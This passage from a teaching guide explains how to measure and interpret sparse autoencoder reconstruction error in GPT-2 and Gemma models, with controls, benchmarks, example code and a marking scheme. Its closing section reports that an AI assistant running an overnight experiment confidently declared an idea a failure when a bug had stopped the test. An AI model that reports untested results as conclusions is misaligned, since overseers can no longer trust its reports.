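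Later work questioned the control. Activations vary a lot in some directions and very little in others, but Gurnee's random vectors were isotropic, meaning that they favored no direction. For a small error $\mathbf{e}$, KL is roughly $\tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{e}^\top H\mathbf{e}$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of KL. There is no gradient term because KL is at its minimum when the error is zero. For errors of length $\varepsilon$ in $n$ dimensions, the average KL is about

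$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{tr}(H)}{n} \quad\text{(isotropic)} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma)}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)} \quad\text{(spread like the activations)}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The second value is higher if the later layers are most sensitive in the directions where activations vary most. Suppose that 10 of 768 directions hold half the variance, and that a unit of squared error costs 0.15 nats in those directions and 0.01 in the rest. An isotropic error then costs 0.012 nats per unit, while an error spread like the activations costs 0.08, nearly seven times as much.

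*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) proposes two controls that take this into account. One uses the difference between two real activations from elsewhere in the data, scaled to the length of the SAE error. The other uses the difference between two random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations. If activations are sums of feature directions, so is the difference between two activations. A control that moved the original activation toward another real one would also subtract part of the original, which raises KL by itself.

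Lee and Heimersheim got the same gap as Gurnee when they used isotropic vectors. With their own controls, KL was generally close to that of the SAE reconstructions, and at layer 6 it was nearly the same for SAEs with a range of L0s. The match varied considerably between layers, and they did not explain why. On this evidence, SAE error is not unusually harmful for its size, though it does about as much damage as a random change to what the activation represents.

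Students can run both kinds of control by adding two entries to the `replacements` dictionary in the splice code:

```
# pool: activations from other documents at the same layer, without BOS
def other(x):                  # one random pool activation per token
    return pool[torch.randint(len(pool), x.shape[:-1])]

def move(x, d):                # go as far from x as the SAE does, along d
    size = (sae(x) - x).norm(dim=-1, keepdim=True)
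    return x + size * d / d.norm(dim=-1, keepdim=True)

replacements["isotropic"] = lambda x: move(x, torch.randn_like(x))
replacements["mixture"]   = lambda x: move(x, other(x) - other(x))
```

The pool has to exclude the start-of-text token, or some of the differences will point along the dominant direction that Delisle and Tan describe. The result to report is the SAE's KL divided by each control's KL at each layer.

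The control should match the error's length at each token, because damage does not grow steadily with distance. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) describes "activation plateaus", regions around real activations where small changes have little effect on the model. The plateaus seem to depend on something SAE features do not fully capture. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024), artificial activations built from SAE features lacked the plateaus that surround real ones.

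A group with more time can also control for the length of the activation. A random vector is almost at right angles to the activation, so adding it makes the activation longer, while SAE reconstructions tend to be shorter. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* avoids this by rotating the activation toward the chosen direction without changing its length. To end up a distance $\varepsilon$ from $\mathbf{x}$, the angle is

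$$\theta = 2\arcsin\frac{\varepsilon}{2\|\mathbf{x}\|}$$

For the Gemma Scope SAE discussed earlier, whose activations are about 149 units long and whose errors are about 60, the angle is 23 degrees. For a fair comparison, students should also rescale the reconstruction to the activation's length before measuring $\varepsilon$.

### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a linear regression on the activation predicts much of the SAE error, so the error isn't purely random noise. They studied SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using 300 texts of 1,024 tokens each. They excluded the first 200 positions of each text, where SAEs do better than usual. This left about 247,000 activations. They fit the regressions on 150,000 of these and tested them on the rest.

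One regression predicted the squared length of the error, with an $R^2$ (the share of variance the prediction explains) between 0.70 and 0.95. The other predicted the error vector itself, with an $R^2$ between 0.15 and 0.72. Shrinkage, which would be an uninteresting explanation, does not fully explain the second result. An error that only shortened the activation would point the same way as the activation, but the predicted errors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with it.

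The regression splits the error into a linear part, which it predicts, and a nonlinear part, which is left over. In the middle layers of both Gemma models, the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant as the number of SAE features increased at a fixed L0, so the reduction in error came from the linear part. At other layers, the nonlinear part fell somewhat as the SAEs grew.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* gives the curve that Engels and colleagues fitted for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B:

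$$\mathrm{FVU} \approx 0.186 + 2.708\,M^{-0.317}$$

With $M$ = 16,384 features, the formula gives an FVU of 31%, and with about a million it gives 22%. The floor of 18.6% is an extrapolation beyond the sizes measured. For the smaller SAE, the linear and nonlinear parts were about equal, so the nonlinear part was about 16% of the variance. If it stays at 16%, it will make up about 70% of the error in the larger SAE.

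Engels and colleagues suggest that SAE error has three sources: features the SAE hasn't learned yet, a dense part of the activation that no short list of features can represent, and "introduced error", meaning mistakes the SAE makes with features it has learned. They suspect that the linear part of the error is mostly missing features and dense structure, and that the nonlinear part is mostly introduced error.

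Several of their experiments fit this idea. When they trained a new SAE on each part, the one for the nonlinear part had a higher FVU (0.59 against 0.54), and its features scored about 5 percentage points lower on an automated interpretability test. They also added known amounts of noise to artificial activations, and their estimates of dense structure and introduced error had correlations of 0.98 and 0.90 with the noise. However, they had built those activations from an SAE's own features, and a similar test with random directions did not work as expected.

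Another result is harder to reconcile with it. Engels and colleagues replaced the SAE's encoder with a slower search for the best features to use. Total FVU fell by 3 to 5%, but the nonlinear part hardly changed. If that part consists mainly of error introduced by the SAE, the fault probably lies in the feature directions rather than in the encoder's choice of features.

Engels and colleagues replaced the model's activations with the reconstruction plus only one part of the error. Each part recovered loss roughly in proportion to its size, so the nonlinear part is not just noise with no effect on the later layers.

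#### Why a predictable error can still be a mystery

An SAE that outputs the mean activation for every token explains none of the variance. Its error is $\mathbf{x} - \boldsymbol{\mu}$, which a linear regression on $\mathbf{x}$ predicts with an $R^2$ of 1. But this prediction is just the activation minus a constant, so it doesn't help anyone understand the activation.

The same applies to better SAEs. A high $R^2$ means that the SAE consistently fails in particular directions, but it doesn't show what those directions represent. To find out, students would have to train another SAE on the linear part, or find the linear part's main directions and read the texts where it is large along them. $R^2$ also doesn't measure quality. In these experiments it tended to fall as SAEs got larger, because there was less left to predict.

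The published values should also be read with care because Engels and colleagues averaged $R^2$ over the coordinates. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that this average is not the share of the total error that the regression predicts. As with FVU, students should sum the numerator and denominator over the coordinates before dividing.

#### Running the regression on GPT-2

The regression needs many more tokens than the activation has coordinates. The 25,600 tokens from the two-hour class are barely enough for GPT-2's 768 coordinates, so 1,000 sequences would be better. The training and test tokens should come from different documents.

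```
# X: activations; E: SAE errors; train and test hold different documents
A = torch.cat([X, torch.ones(len(X), 1)], dim=1)    # ones: the intercept
B = torch.linalg.lstsq(A[train], E[train]).solution
rest = E[test] - A[test] @ B                        # nonlinear part

r2 = 1 - (rest**2).sum() / ((E[test] - E[test].mean(0))**2).sum()
fvu_nonlinear = (rest**2).sum() / ((X[test] - X[test].mean(0))**2).sum()
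```

The least-squares fit should run on the CPU. TransformerLens centers GPT-2's activations, so one coordinate is always determined by the others, and PyTorch's default GPU method for least squares doesn't work in that case.

Students can then splice in the reconstruction plus the linear part and, separately, the reconstruction plus the nonlinear part on the test documents. Adding both parts back must restore the clean loss. This release has only one GPT-2 SAE per layer, so a group that wants to see how each part changes with SAE size should use the four widths in Gemma Scope 2.

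### Finding the tokens where the error does damage

Engels and colleagues also compared the error on individual tokens across SAEs of different sizes, all with an L0 of about 60. They could predict a large SAE's squared error on each token well by multiplying a smaller SAE's squared error by a constant, although the predictions got worse as the difference in size grew. A larger dictionary mostly makes smaller errors on the same difficult tokens. In his MIT thesis, *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels (2025) reports that the poorly reconstructed tokens are also largely the same across levels of sparsity.

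These results describe the size of the error, not how much it changes the model's output. Gurnee measured that change using KL divergence and found that tokens with an unusually large KL at one layer tended to have one at other layers too. He saw no obvious pattern among the 20 worst kinds of token at layer 6. The same token also had a low KL in some contexts and a high KL in others, so the cause probably lies more in the context than in the token itself.

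A student group can test both kinds of consistency with two SAEs of different sizes:

1. Run both SAEs on the same text. For each token, save the KL, the loss increase and the squared error.
2. Rank the tokens by KL, which is less noisy than the loss increase, and compare the worst 1% for each SAE. In a sample of 25,600 tokens, each list has 256 entries, and two unrelated lists would share only two or three.
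3. Repeat the comparison with squared error, then with squared error divided by the activation's squared distance from the mean, so that long activations don't dominate the list.
4. Take 50 tokens from the worst list and 50 at random, shuffle them, and have someone who doesn't know which is which sort them into categories such as names, numbers or code.

The last step guards against seeing patterns that aren't there, since almost any list of 50 odd-looking tokens suggests a theory.

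A large KL at one token can also come from an error at an earlier token, because attention carries information forward. To find the source, students can splice in the reconstruction at one position and measure KL there and at the next few positions. Gurnee did this at position 32 and measured the following 16 tokens. The SAE reconstruction increased KL more than the random control did, both at that token and at the ones after it.

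### Error terms in circuit graphs

SAE error also causes trouble for researchers who use features to trace how a model produces a particular answer. They draw a graph with features as nodes and arrows showing how one feature influences another. Many of these graphs use transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input.

The graphs also include error nodes, because the features never reproduce the model exactly. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which replaces each MLP with its transcoder and adds back the transcoder's error on the given prompt. The output then matches the original by construction, as in the control that adds the SAE error back, so the match is not evidence that the features explain the output. It also holds only for that prompt, because the error terms differ between prompts.

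A better measure is the share of influence in the graph that passes through error nodes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that in Anthropic's work on an 18-layer model, 63% of the influence from the prompt to the output passed through at least one error node when each layer had its own transcoder. With a cross-layer transcoder that had the same total number of features, the share fell to 39%. Part of that improvement may come from shorter paths, which averaged 2.3 steps instead of 3.7 and so had fewer chances to include an error node. These percentages measure influence, so they cannot be compared directly with FVU.

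#### A partial result from AI Safety Camp

A team at AI Safety Camp, a program for collaborative research projects, tried to find out what the error nodes in one circuit do. They used SAEs from Gemma Scope and tested Gemma 2 2B on a grammar task. In a text such as "The girls that the assistants hate", the next verb has to agree with "girls". The team measured the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong verb forms.

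The researchers suspected that the error nodes contain intermediate steps in the computation of features that only later SAEs can represent. When they replaced the error terms at the last token with their averages in almost every layer, the circuit kept only 13% of the model's performance. They then restored 25 features in each of layers 18 and 19 to their original values, and performance rose to around 80%. Much of the influence of the earlier error terms therefore seems to pass through fairly few later features.

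This result fits their hypothesis without confirming it. The error terms could just as well contain ordinary features that the SAEs missed, which then influence the features in layers 18 and 19. A commenter suggested instead that removing the error may give the later layers activations unlike any they normally receive. The team replied that putting in error terms from a different prompt pushed the model toward the other verb form, which suggests the errors contain information about the prompt. They had hoped to settle the question by training a dictionary that spans several layers, but too many of its features were dead.

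Two of their problems are useful warnings for students. Their performance measure was a ratio whose denominator was close to zero on prompts where the model's confidence was low, so it gave absurd values there. When they kept only the prompts with high confidence, about a third of them, the average for one circuit fell from 0.83 to 0.53. Simple classifiers also worked better at first on the SAE error than on the full activation, but this advantage disappeared when they trained the classifiers with a better method.

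Students can run a small version of the project in a notebook. They write pairs of prompts that differ only in "girl" and "girls", and keep the pairs where the unmodified model gives the correct verb a clearly higher probability. For each singular prompt, they replace the activation at the last token with its SAE reconstruction and add the error from the plural version. As a control, they add the error from a different singular prompt. If the plural error shifts probability toward the plural verb more than the control does, the error contains information about grammatical number that the SAE's features don't capture. The result may differ between layers, so the test is worth running at several.

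### Reducing the damage by fine-tuning

A short period of extra training can remove a good part of the loss increase. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, fine-tuned the SAE on a combination of squared error and KL:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{squared error}}{\mathrm{KL}}$$

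The code recalculates $\alpha$ for every batch so that the squared error and KL terms have equal weight. It must treat $\alpha$ as a constant when it computes gradients, because otherwise $\alpha$ times KL equals the squared error and KL drops out of the training. The fine-tuning used 15 to 25 million tokens and reduced the loss increase by 20 to 50%.

Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the SAE fixed and fine-tuned the language model around it. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds the product of two small matrices to each of the model's weight matrices and trains only the small matrices. Training on 15 million tokens reduced the loss increase from Gemma Scope SAEs by 30 to 55%.

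The method also helped with several SAEs at once. With three SAEs in Llama 3.1 8B, the model's total loss fell from 3.55 to 2.45 nats, and with seven it fell from 7.83 to 2.78. In an experiment with one SAE, however, the method made the loss worse on 37% of tokens.

In both studies, much simpler changes gave most of the benefit. Karvonen got more than half of the improvement from a rank-2 change to the SAE's weights, the equivalent of adjusting them in only two directions. Chen and colleagues got 88% of their improvement by adapting only the layer right after the SAE. Karvonen also found that combining methods added little, which suggests the methods all correct the same error.

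#### Whether the features explain more afterward

A lower loss increase can mean either that the features now account for more of the model's computation or that something else is making up for what they leave out. For example, the SAE described earlier returns half of the true value because of shrinkage. If fine-tuning makes the next layer double its input, the loss increase disappears, but the SAE's output is still half the true value.

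This objection applies to the Gemma Scope results of Chen and colleagues. They adapted only the layers after the SAE, so the SAE's input, active features and reconstruction did not change, and neither did FVU or L0. A person reading the features would learn nothing more about the text and would be studying a slightly altered model.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether the adapted model might be reaching the same predictions by a different route. On 500,000 tokens, the activations after the SAE were slightly closer to the original model's with the adapters than without them. This is some evidence that the adapters repair the original computation, though they don't make the features any more complete.

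Some of the gain may also have little to do with the SAE. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Gemma 2 2B scored 49.3% on its own and 44.2% with the SAE. The adapters raised the score with the SAE to 45.8%, but also raised the score without the SAE to 50.0%.

Fine-tuning the SAE more plausibly explains more, because it changes the features and leaves the model the same. Keeping squared error in the training loss also matters, because when Karvonen trained on KL alone, the effect on the model's predictions was almost identical but squared error was much worse. Fine-tuning did not clearly improve the features, though. On SAEBench, fine-tuned ReLU SAEs did better on some tests and worse on others, and the changes for TopK SAEs were smaller and inconsistent.

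The line between explaining more and compensating can be very thin. Suppose an adapter right after the SAE applies a matrix $C$ to the reconstruction. Leaving out the biases,

$$C\,(W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}) = (C\,W_{\text{dec}})\,\mathbf{f}$$

The left side is an unchanged SAE followed by a correction, and the right side is an SAE with different feature directions. Both have the same features active on each token, with the same values. The spliced loss is also the same, so we can't use it to tell which description is right.

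Students can use this identity to run a version that needs little compute and no gradient training. They use the earlier regression code to predict the activation from the reconstruction, then splice in the prediction on new documents. If the loss increase falls, some of the damage came from information that the active features contained but the decoder expressed badly. Removing the rest of the increase would take either a more complicated correction or features that the SAE doesn't have. The regression minimizes squared error rather than KL, so it may reduce the loss increase less than Karvonen's fine-tuning does.

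A group with a GPU and a few weeks can try the full fine-tuning on Pythia-160M, the smaller of Karvonen's two models. The group should also train a second copy of the SAE on the same tokens with squared error alone, because extra training could by itself reduce the loss increase. For each version, it should measure the loss increase, FVU and L0, and check how many features still have the same top examples.

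## Writing up and marking the result

A good write-up distinguishes the variance that the autoencoder leaves unexplained at one site, the increase in prediction loss from splicing in its reconstruction there, and the amount of the model's computation that people don't understand. The exercise measures only the first two.

The Gemma Scope SAE at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B leaves 25% of the variance unexplained and raises the loss by 0.11 nats. A student can report both numbers with confidence, but there is no agreed unit for the amount of computation people don't understand, and no formula for calculating it from those two numbers.

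### Which claims the measurements support

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The SAE explains 90% of the variance at this site | Pooled FVU on held-out text, with L0 and an interval |
| Replacing the activation adds 0.15 nats of loss | A splice that passes its controls |
| This feature represents a particular concept | A test of its label on new text, and of its effect on the model |
| These features explain how the model does a task | Changes to the features that alter the model's answers as predicted, on new prompts |
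| We understand 90% of the model | More than any of these measurements can provide |

Readers easily mistake the first claim for the last. The first is weaker partly because a feature can improve the reconstruction without anyone knowing what it means. Karvonen and colleagues score interpretability by having a language model write a description of each feature, then use that description to predict which of 14 text sequences activate the feature. Ten of the sequences are random and four come from text that activates the feature, so always answering "no" would be right about 71% of the time. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* reports an average accuracy of 84% for a Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 features. The descriptions are therefore informative, but many must be incomplete or wrong.

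Students can check this on a short passage by testing the labels of the active features, setting those with bad labels to zero, and decoding the rest. If variance explained falls from 90% to 60%, the features with usable labels account for only about two-thirds of what the SAE reconstructs.

The first claim also covers only one site. Gemma 2 2B has 78 sites, counting the residual stream, attention output and MLP output at each of its 26 layers. Even a perfect description of one site would leave out how the model produced the activations there. A feature for plural subjects at layer 12 shows that this information is present at that layer, but not which attention heads moved it there or how later layers use it.

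### Does better reconstruction mean better features?

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench to find out whether SAEs that reconstruct better also do better on other tests. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types, all on the same text in the same order. The SAEs had between 4,000 and 65,000 features and L0s from about 20 to 1,000. Most of their conclusions come from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

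Besides loss recovered and the interpretability score, SAEBench has six tests:

- Sparse probing measures how well one or a few features identify a known concept, such as the language of a text.
- Absorption measures how often a general feature fails because more specific features have taken over some of its cases. A "starts with S" feature might be active on 95% of words that start with S and miss the rest.
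- RAVEL measures whether changing features can alter one fact without altering related ones. For example, the model should place Paris in Japan but still answer that Parisians speak French.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) measures whether deleting a few features stops a classifier from relying on an irrelevant concept, such as gender when it predicts a profession.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) measures whether deleting the features for one concept harms the classifier for that concept but not the others.
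- Unlearning measures whether suppressing features removes knowledge of dangerous biology without harming other knowledge.

The clearest mismatch involved Matryoshka SAEs, in which nested parts of the dictionary each learn to reconstruct the activation on their own. They reconstructed activations less well than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs at typical L0s, but had the best scores on five of the eight measures: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. ReLU SAEs had the worst loss recovered, but the widest ones with an L0 above 200 were the best at identifying a concept from a single feature.

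Larger dictionaries generally improved loss recovered and interpretability but worsened absorption, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. In the much smaller Pythia-160M, the Matryoshka advantage on SCR disappeared. Karvonen and colleagues think small models may represent the tested concepts too weakly for these tests to work.

Later evidence undermines two of the five Matryoshka wins, those on SCR and TPP. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* found that both scores can fall as an SAE trains, and that SCR ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of 35 trained ones on artificial data. It advises against using either test. It did not examine absorption, so that result still stands but has had less scrutiny.

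The same paper estimates how far apart two single-run scores must be for the difference to exceed evaluation noise. If five evaluations of the same SAE have a standard deviation of $s$, the threshold is about $3.93s$, which is 0.035 for sparse probing with one feature, 0.016 for the interpretability score and 0.004 for RAVEL's combined score. These thresholds don't include variation from retraining an SAE with a different seed.

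When the paper compared four similar Matryoshka designs, only 7 of 34 metrics could reliably distinguish them, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. Students therefore have good reason to measure reconstruction, since it is much less noisy than most of the alternatives, although it doesn't measure feature quality.

### Testing SAEs on known features

On a real model, a bad score could come from a flaw in the test, because nobody knows the true features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) avoids this problem by generating activations from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. The features vary in how often they are active, and many form trees in which a feature can be active only when its more general parent is.

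They trained five types of SAE, each with 4,096 features, at L0s from 15 to 45. One of their measures of recovery pairs the SAE's directions with true directions and averages the cosine similarities. The other, F1, measures whether each SAE feature is active at the right times:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Precision, $P$, is the share of the SAE feature's active tokens on which the true feature is also active. Recall, $R$, is the share of the true feature's active tokens on which the SAE feature is also active. Suppose the true feature is active on 100 tokens and the SAE feature on 120, with 90 in common. Precision is 0.75, recall is 0.9 and F1 is 0.82.

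Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose features one at a time to fit whatever is still missing from the reconstruction, explained the most variance but recovered the true features poorly. Matryoshka SAEs had the best recovery, with an F1 of up to about 0.88, although they reconstructed less well. Classifiers trained on the true labels reached 0.974, so the activations contained enough information to do better.

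Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then changed the number of dimensions. With fewer dimensions, the features overlap more, and matching pursuit SAEs explained more variance but recovered the features less well. A student who measured only explained variance would have concluded that these SAEs had improved.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) found a similar gap even when the SAEs had the correct L0 and number of features. The artificial data had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. When some features were common and others rare, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, and the other three recovered only 7 to 9%, almost all of them common ones.

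One of those three was the Matryoshka SAE, which did best on SynthSAEBench. The results may differ because SynthSAEBench arranges many of its features in a hierarchy, which suits the Matryoshka design. Because both results come from artificial data, neither shows which SAE is best for a language model or what share of the model's features an SAE would recover. But in both cases, variance explained was a bad guide to feature recovery.

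Korznikov and colleagues also tested real activations. They compared fully trained SAEs with baselines in which some of the weights stayed at or near their random starting values:

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing (RAVEL) | 0.72 | 0.73 |

"Partly random" can be misleading here, because one baseline lets each feature direction move until its cosine similarity with its starting direction drops to 0.8. Up to 36% of the direction's squared length can therefore come from training, which leaves a lot of room for learning. Still, the gaps are small enough that a high score on these tests is weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features.

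### Perfect reconstruction can have more than one explanation

Even if an SAE reproduced every activation exactly, its features might not be the ones the model uses, because different sets of features can produce the same reconstruction.

Suppose a model's activations include $(3, 2)$ and $(4, 3)$. Two dictionaries with two features each can reproduce both exactly:

| Feature directions | Values for $(3, 2)$ | Values for $(4, 3)$ |
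|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ | 3 and 2 | 4 and 3 |
| $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 |

Both dictionaries have an FVU of 0, an L0 of 2 and no loss increase. But from the first activation to the second, both features get stronger in the first dictionary, while only one does in the second dictionary. A student would therefore describe the change differently depending on the dictionary. Splicing can't show which description is right, because the reconstructions are identical.

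Real SAEs have this problem too. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained identically except for the random seed shared only about 30% of their features. A group that wants to claim it has found the model's own features should at least check whether those features reappear when it retrains the SAE with a different seed.

### Does the loss increase matter?

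Researchers disagree about how much a loss increase should count against an SAE. In the comments on *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, one person argued that comparing the spliced model with a smaller model makes sense only if the spliced model is supposed to work as well as the original on all kinds of text. Explaining a narrow task or monitoring a model for lies doesn't require that.

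Another commenter wouldn't trust even the narrow explanations, because almost any method can reconstruct the activations on a small enough set of texts. For a single token, one direction is enough to reconstruct them perfectly, but the explanation would be useless on the next prompt. The commenter also argued that a network can't have a separate algorithm for every task, so it must reuse general ones. If features seem to explain each task but can't reconstruct activations across all text, they probably don't capture those general algorithms, and predictions about behavior such as deception could be wrong. On this view, a low loss increase is necessary but not sufficient for trusting the explanations.

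The crux is how much a model reuses the same algorithms. One respondent suggested that large models may instead rely on a huge number of simple heuristics, in which case a narrow explanation could be correct by itself. The respondent also pointed out that some explanations of narrow tasks had generalized fairly well to adversarial examples, but admitted that neither side could prove its case.

A small experiment in the same thread shows why narrow explanations need testing on new prompts. An attention head in the original model attended to "Mary" and not "John". Keeping only the three strongest SAE features preserved this, so an explanation based on those three would have looked complete. But when the experimenter replaced "John" with "Martha", the head needed more features to pick out "Mary".

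Students should match the test to the claim. If they claim to have found a general mechanism, they should measure the loss increase on varied text. If the claim is about one task, they should test on new prompts for that task, including difficult ones. If they are proposing a monitor, they should measure how reliably it detects its target compared with a simpler method.

SAEs have often lost that last comparison. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence, including a study with 113 classification tasks in which classifiers trained on SAE features did no better than classifiers trained directly on the activations. This is unsurprising, because the reconstruction can't contain more information than the activation it came from. In another study, prompting and fine-tuning were better than SAEs at making a model write about a chosen concept.

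Peng and colleagues argue that these results concern concepts the researcher already knows, and that SAEs are more useful for finding unknown ones. For example, a researcher can train an SAE on news headlines and look for features that predict clicks. If one seems to represent surprise, the researcher can test, without the SAE, whether surprising headlines get more clicks. The discovery doesn't depend on a low loss increase. However, failing to find a concept this way doesn't show that the model lacks it, because it could be in the part the SAE leaves out.

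*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about one research team's change of direction, similarly favors tasks that researchers can test on today's models. A student taking this approach should choose the task and a simple baseline before choosing an SAE.

### A model results paragraph

This example uses made-up numbers for the two-hour class:

> We tested the GPT-2 small SAE that reads the residual stream before block 8 (24,576 features) on 200 OpenWebText documents, each cut to 128 tokens including the start-of-text token. We spliced in the reconstruction at every position but left the start token's activation out of FVU and L0. The SAE explained 84% of the variance (95% interval 83–85%, pooled formula) with an L0 of 64. Splicing raised the loss from 3.35 to 3.50 nats, an increase of 0.15 (0.14–0.17). We had predicted 0.10 to 0.20. Loss recovered was 98%, using a zero-ablation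 loss of 10.90. Splicing in the original activation and adding back the SAE error both reproduced the clean loss. The reconstruction therefore loses or distorts information that GPT-2 uses to predict short web texts. We did not test what the features mean.

The second-to-last sentence mentions distortion because a splice can't distinguish missing information from misleading information that the SAE has added.

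### Reporting checklist

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Model and SAE | Exact names and versions, number of features, and whether the model is a base or chat version |
| Site | Layer, part of the layer, and whether the SAE reads before or after the block |
| Data | Source, number of documents and tokens, and any possible overlap with the SAE's training text |
| Context length | Length in the test and in the SAE's training |
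| Excluded tokens | Which tokens the averages omit, and whether the splice still replaces their activations |
| Formula | The FVU formula with its sums, and the source of the mean |
| Dominant direction | The first principal component's share of the variance, and the FVU outside it if that share is large |
| L0 | The measured value over the same tokens as FVU |
| Loss | Clean loss, spliced loss and their difference in nats |
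| Baseline | Type of ablation and its loss, if the report includes loss recovered |
| Interval | Method, number of documents, and whether it covers more than one training run |
| Controls | The result of each control, including any that failed |

Most entries need only a few words. SAEBench, for example, uses OpenWebText, 128-token contexts and a zero-ablation baseline for its basic metrics. It measures loss recovered on 3,200 sequences and sparsity on 32,000, and leaves out beginning-of-sequence, end-of-sequence and padding tokens.

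### Marking scheme

The mark should not depend on the size of the loss increase. A group that correctly measures a bad SAE has done the exercise well, and rewarding low numbers would encourage students to keep bugs that produce them.

| Part | Marks | Requirements for full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 20 | Numerical predictions with reasons, submitted before the first run, and a discussion of any that were wrong |
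| Controls | 25 | Both splice controls and an ablation, with an explanation of which bugs each could miss |
| Measurements | 20 | Correct FVU, L0 and loss increase, with intervals from resampling documents |
| Claims | 25 | Evidence for every claim, and at least one other explanation considered |
| Reproducibility | 10 | A complete checklist and code that another group can run |

Students should submit their predictions through a form that records the time. The published GPT-2 results are easy to look up, so the questions should cover something new. For example, students could predict whether the loss increase will be larger on Python code or on news articles, and by how much. Marks should depend on the reasoning, since a wrong prediction with a clear reason often shows more of the student's understanding than a lucky guess does.

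If a group correctly measures 98% loss recovered but concludes that the SAE captures 98% of the model's behavior, it should lose marks for claims but not for measurement. A group whose control fails should get most of the control marks if it reports the failure and narrows down the cause.

There seems to be no published study of what students learn from this exercise, so these weights are a matter of judgment. An instructor could collect some evidence by giving students a short SAE report with several unsupported claims before the exercise and a similar report afterward. The instructor would then count how many of the unsupported claims students find in each.

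### AI assistants

AI assistants can write all the code for this exercise and do much harder work on SAEs. In a 2026 experiment, a researcher asked Claude Opus 4.6 to improve SAEs on SynthSAEBench and left it running overnight. It repeatedly chose an idea, tested it and wrote a report. By morning, F1 had risen from 0.88 to 0.95. Within another day, with occasional suggestions from the researcher, F1 reached 0.97, about the same as the classifiers trained with the right answers. One improvement came from a 2010 algorithm that the researcher had never heard of.

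Claude also made a mistake in the experiment that students could easily make. A bug prevented one run from testing the idea, but Claude confidently concluded that the idea didn't work. It found the problem only after the researcher told it to check whether the code was running. The gains may also be specific to the benchmark. The main new method failed on real language models at its original setting, and with a gentler setting the researcher couldn't distinguish its effect from noise.

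Working code is therefore weak evidence that a student understands the measurement. Unless the course already has a policy, the simplest rule is to allow assistants for code, but require students to disclose how they used them and to submit their predictions before using one. The instructor can also spend five minutes with each group, changing one line of its notebook and asking what will happen to each number. For example, if the new line adds the SAE error back, students should predict that the loss increase will fall to zero while FVU stays the same, because it is computed from the reconstruction alone.
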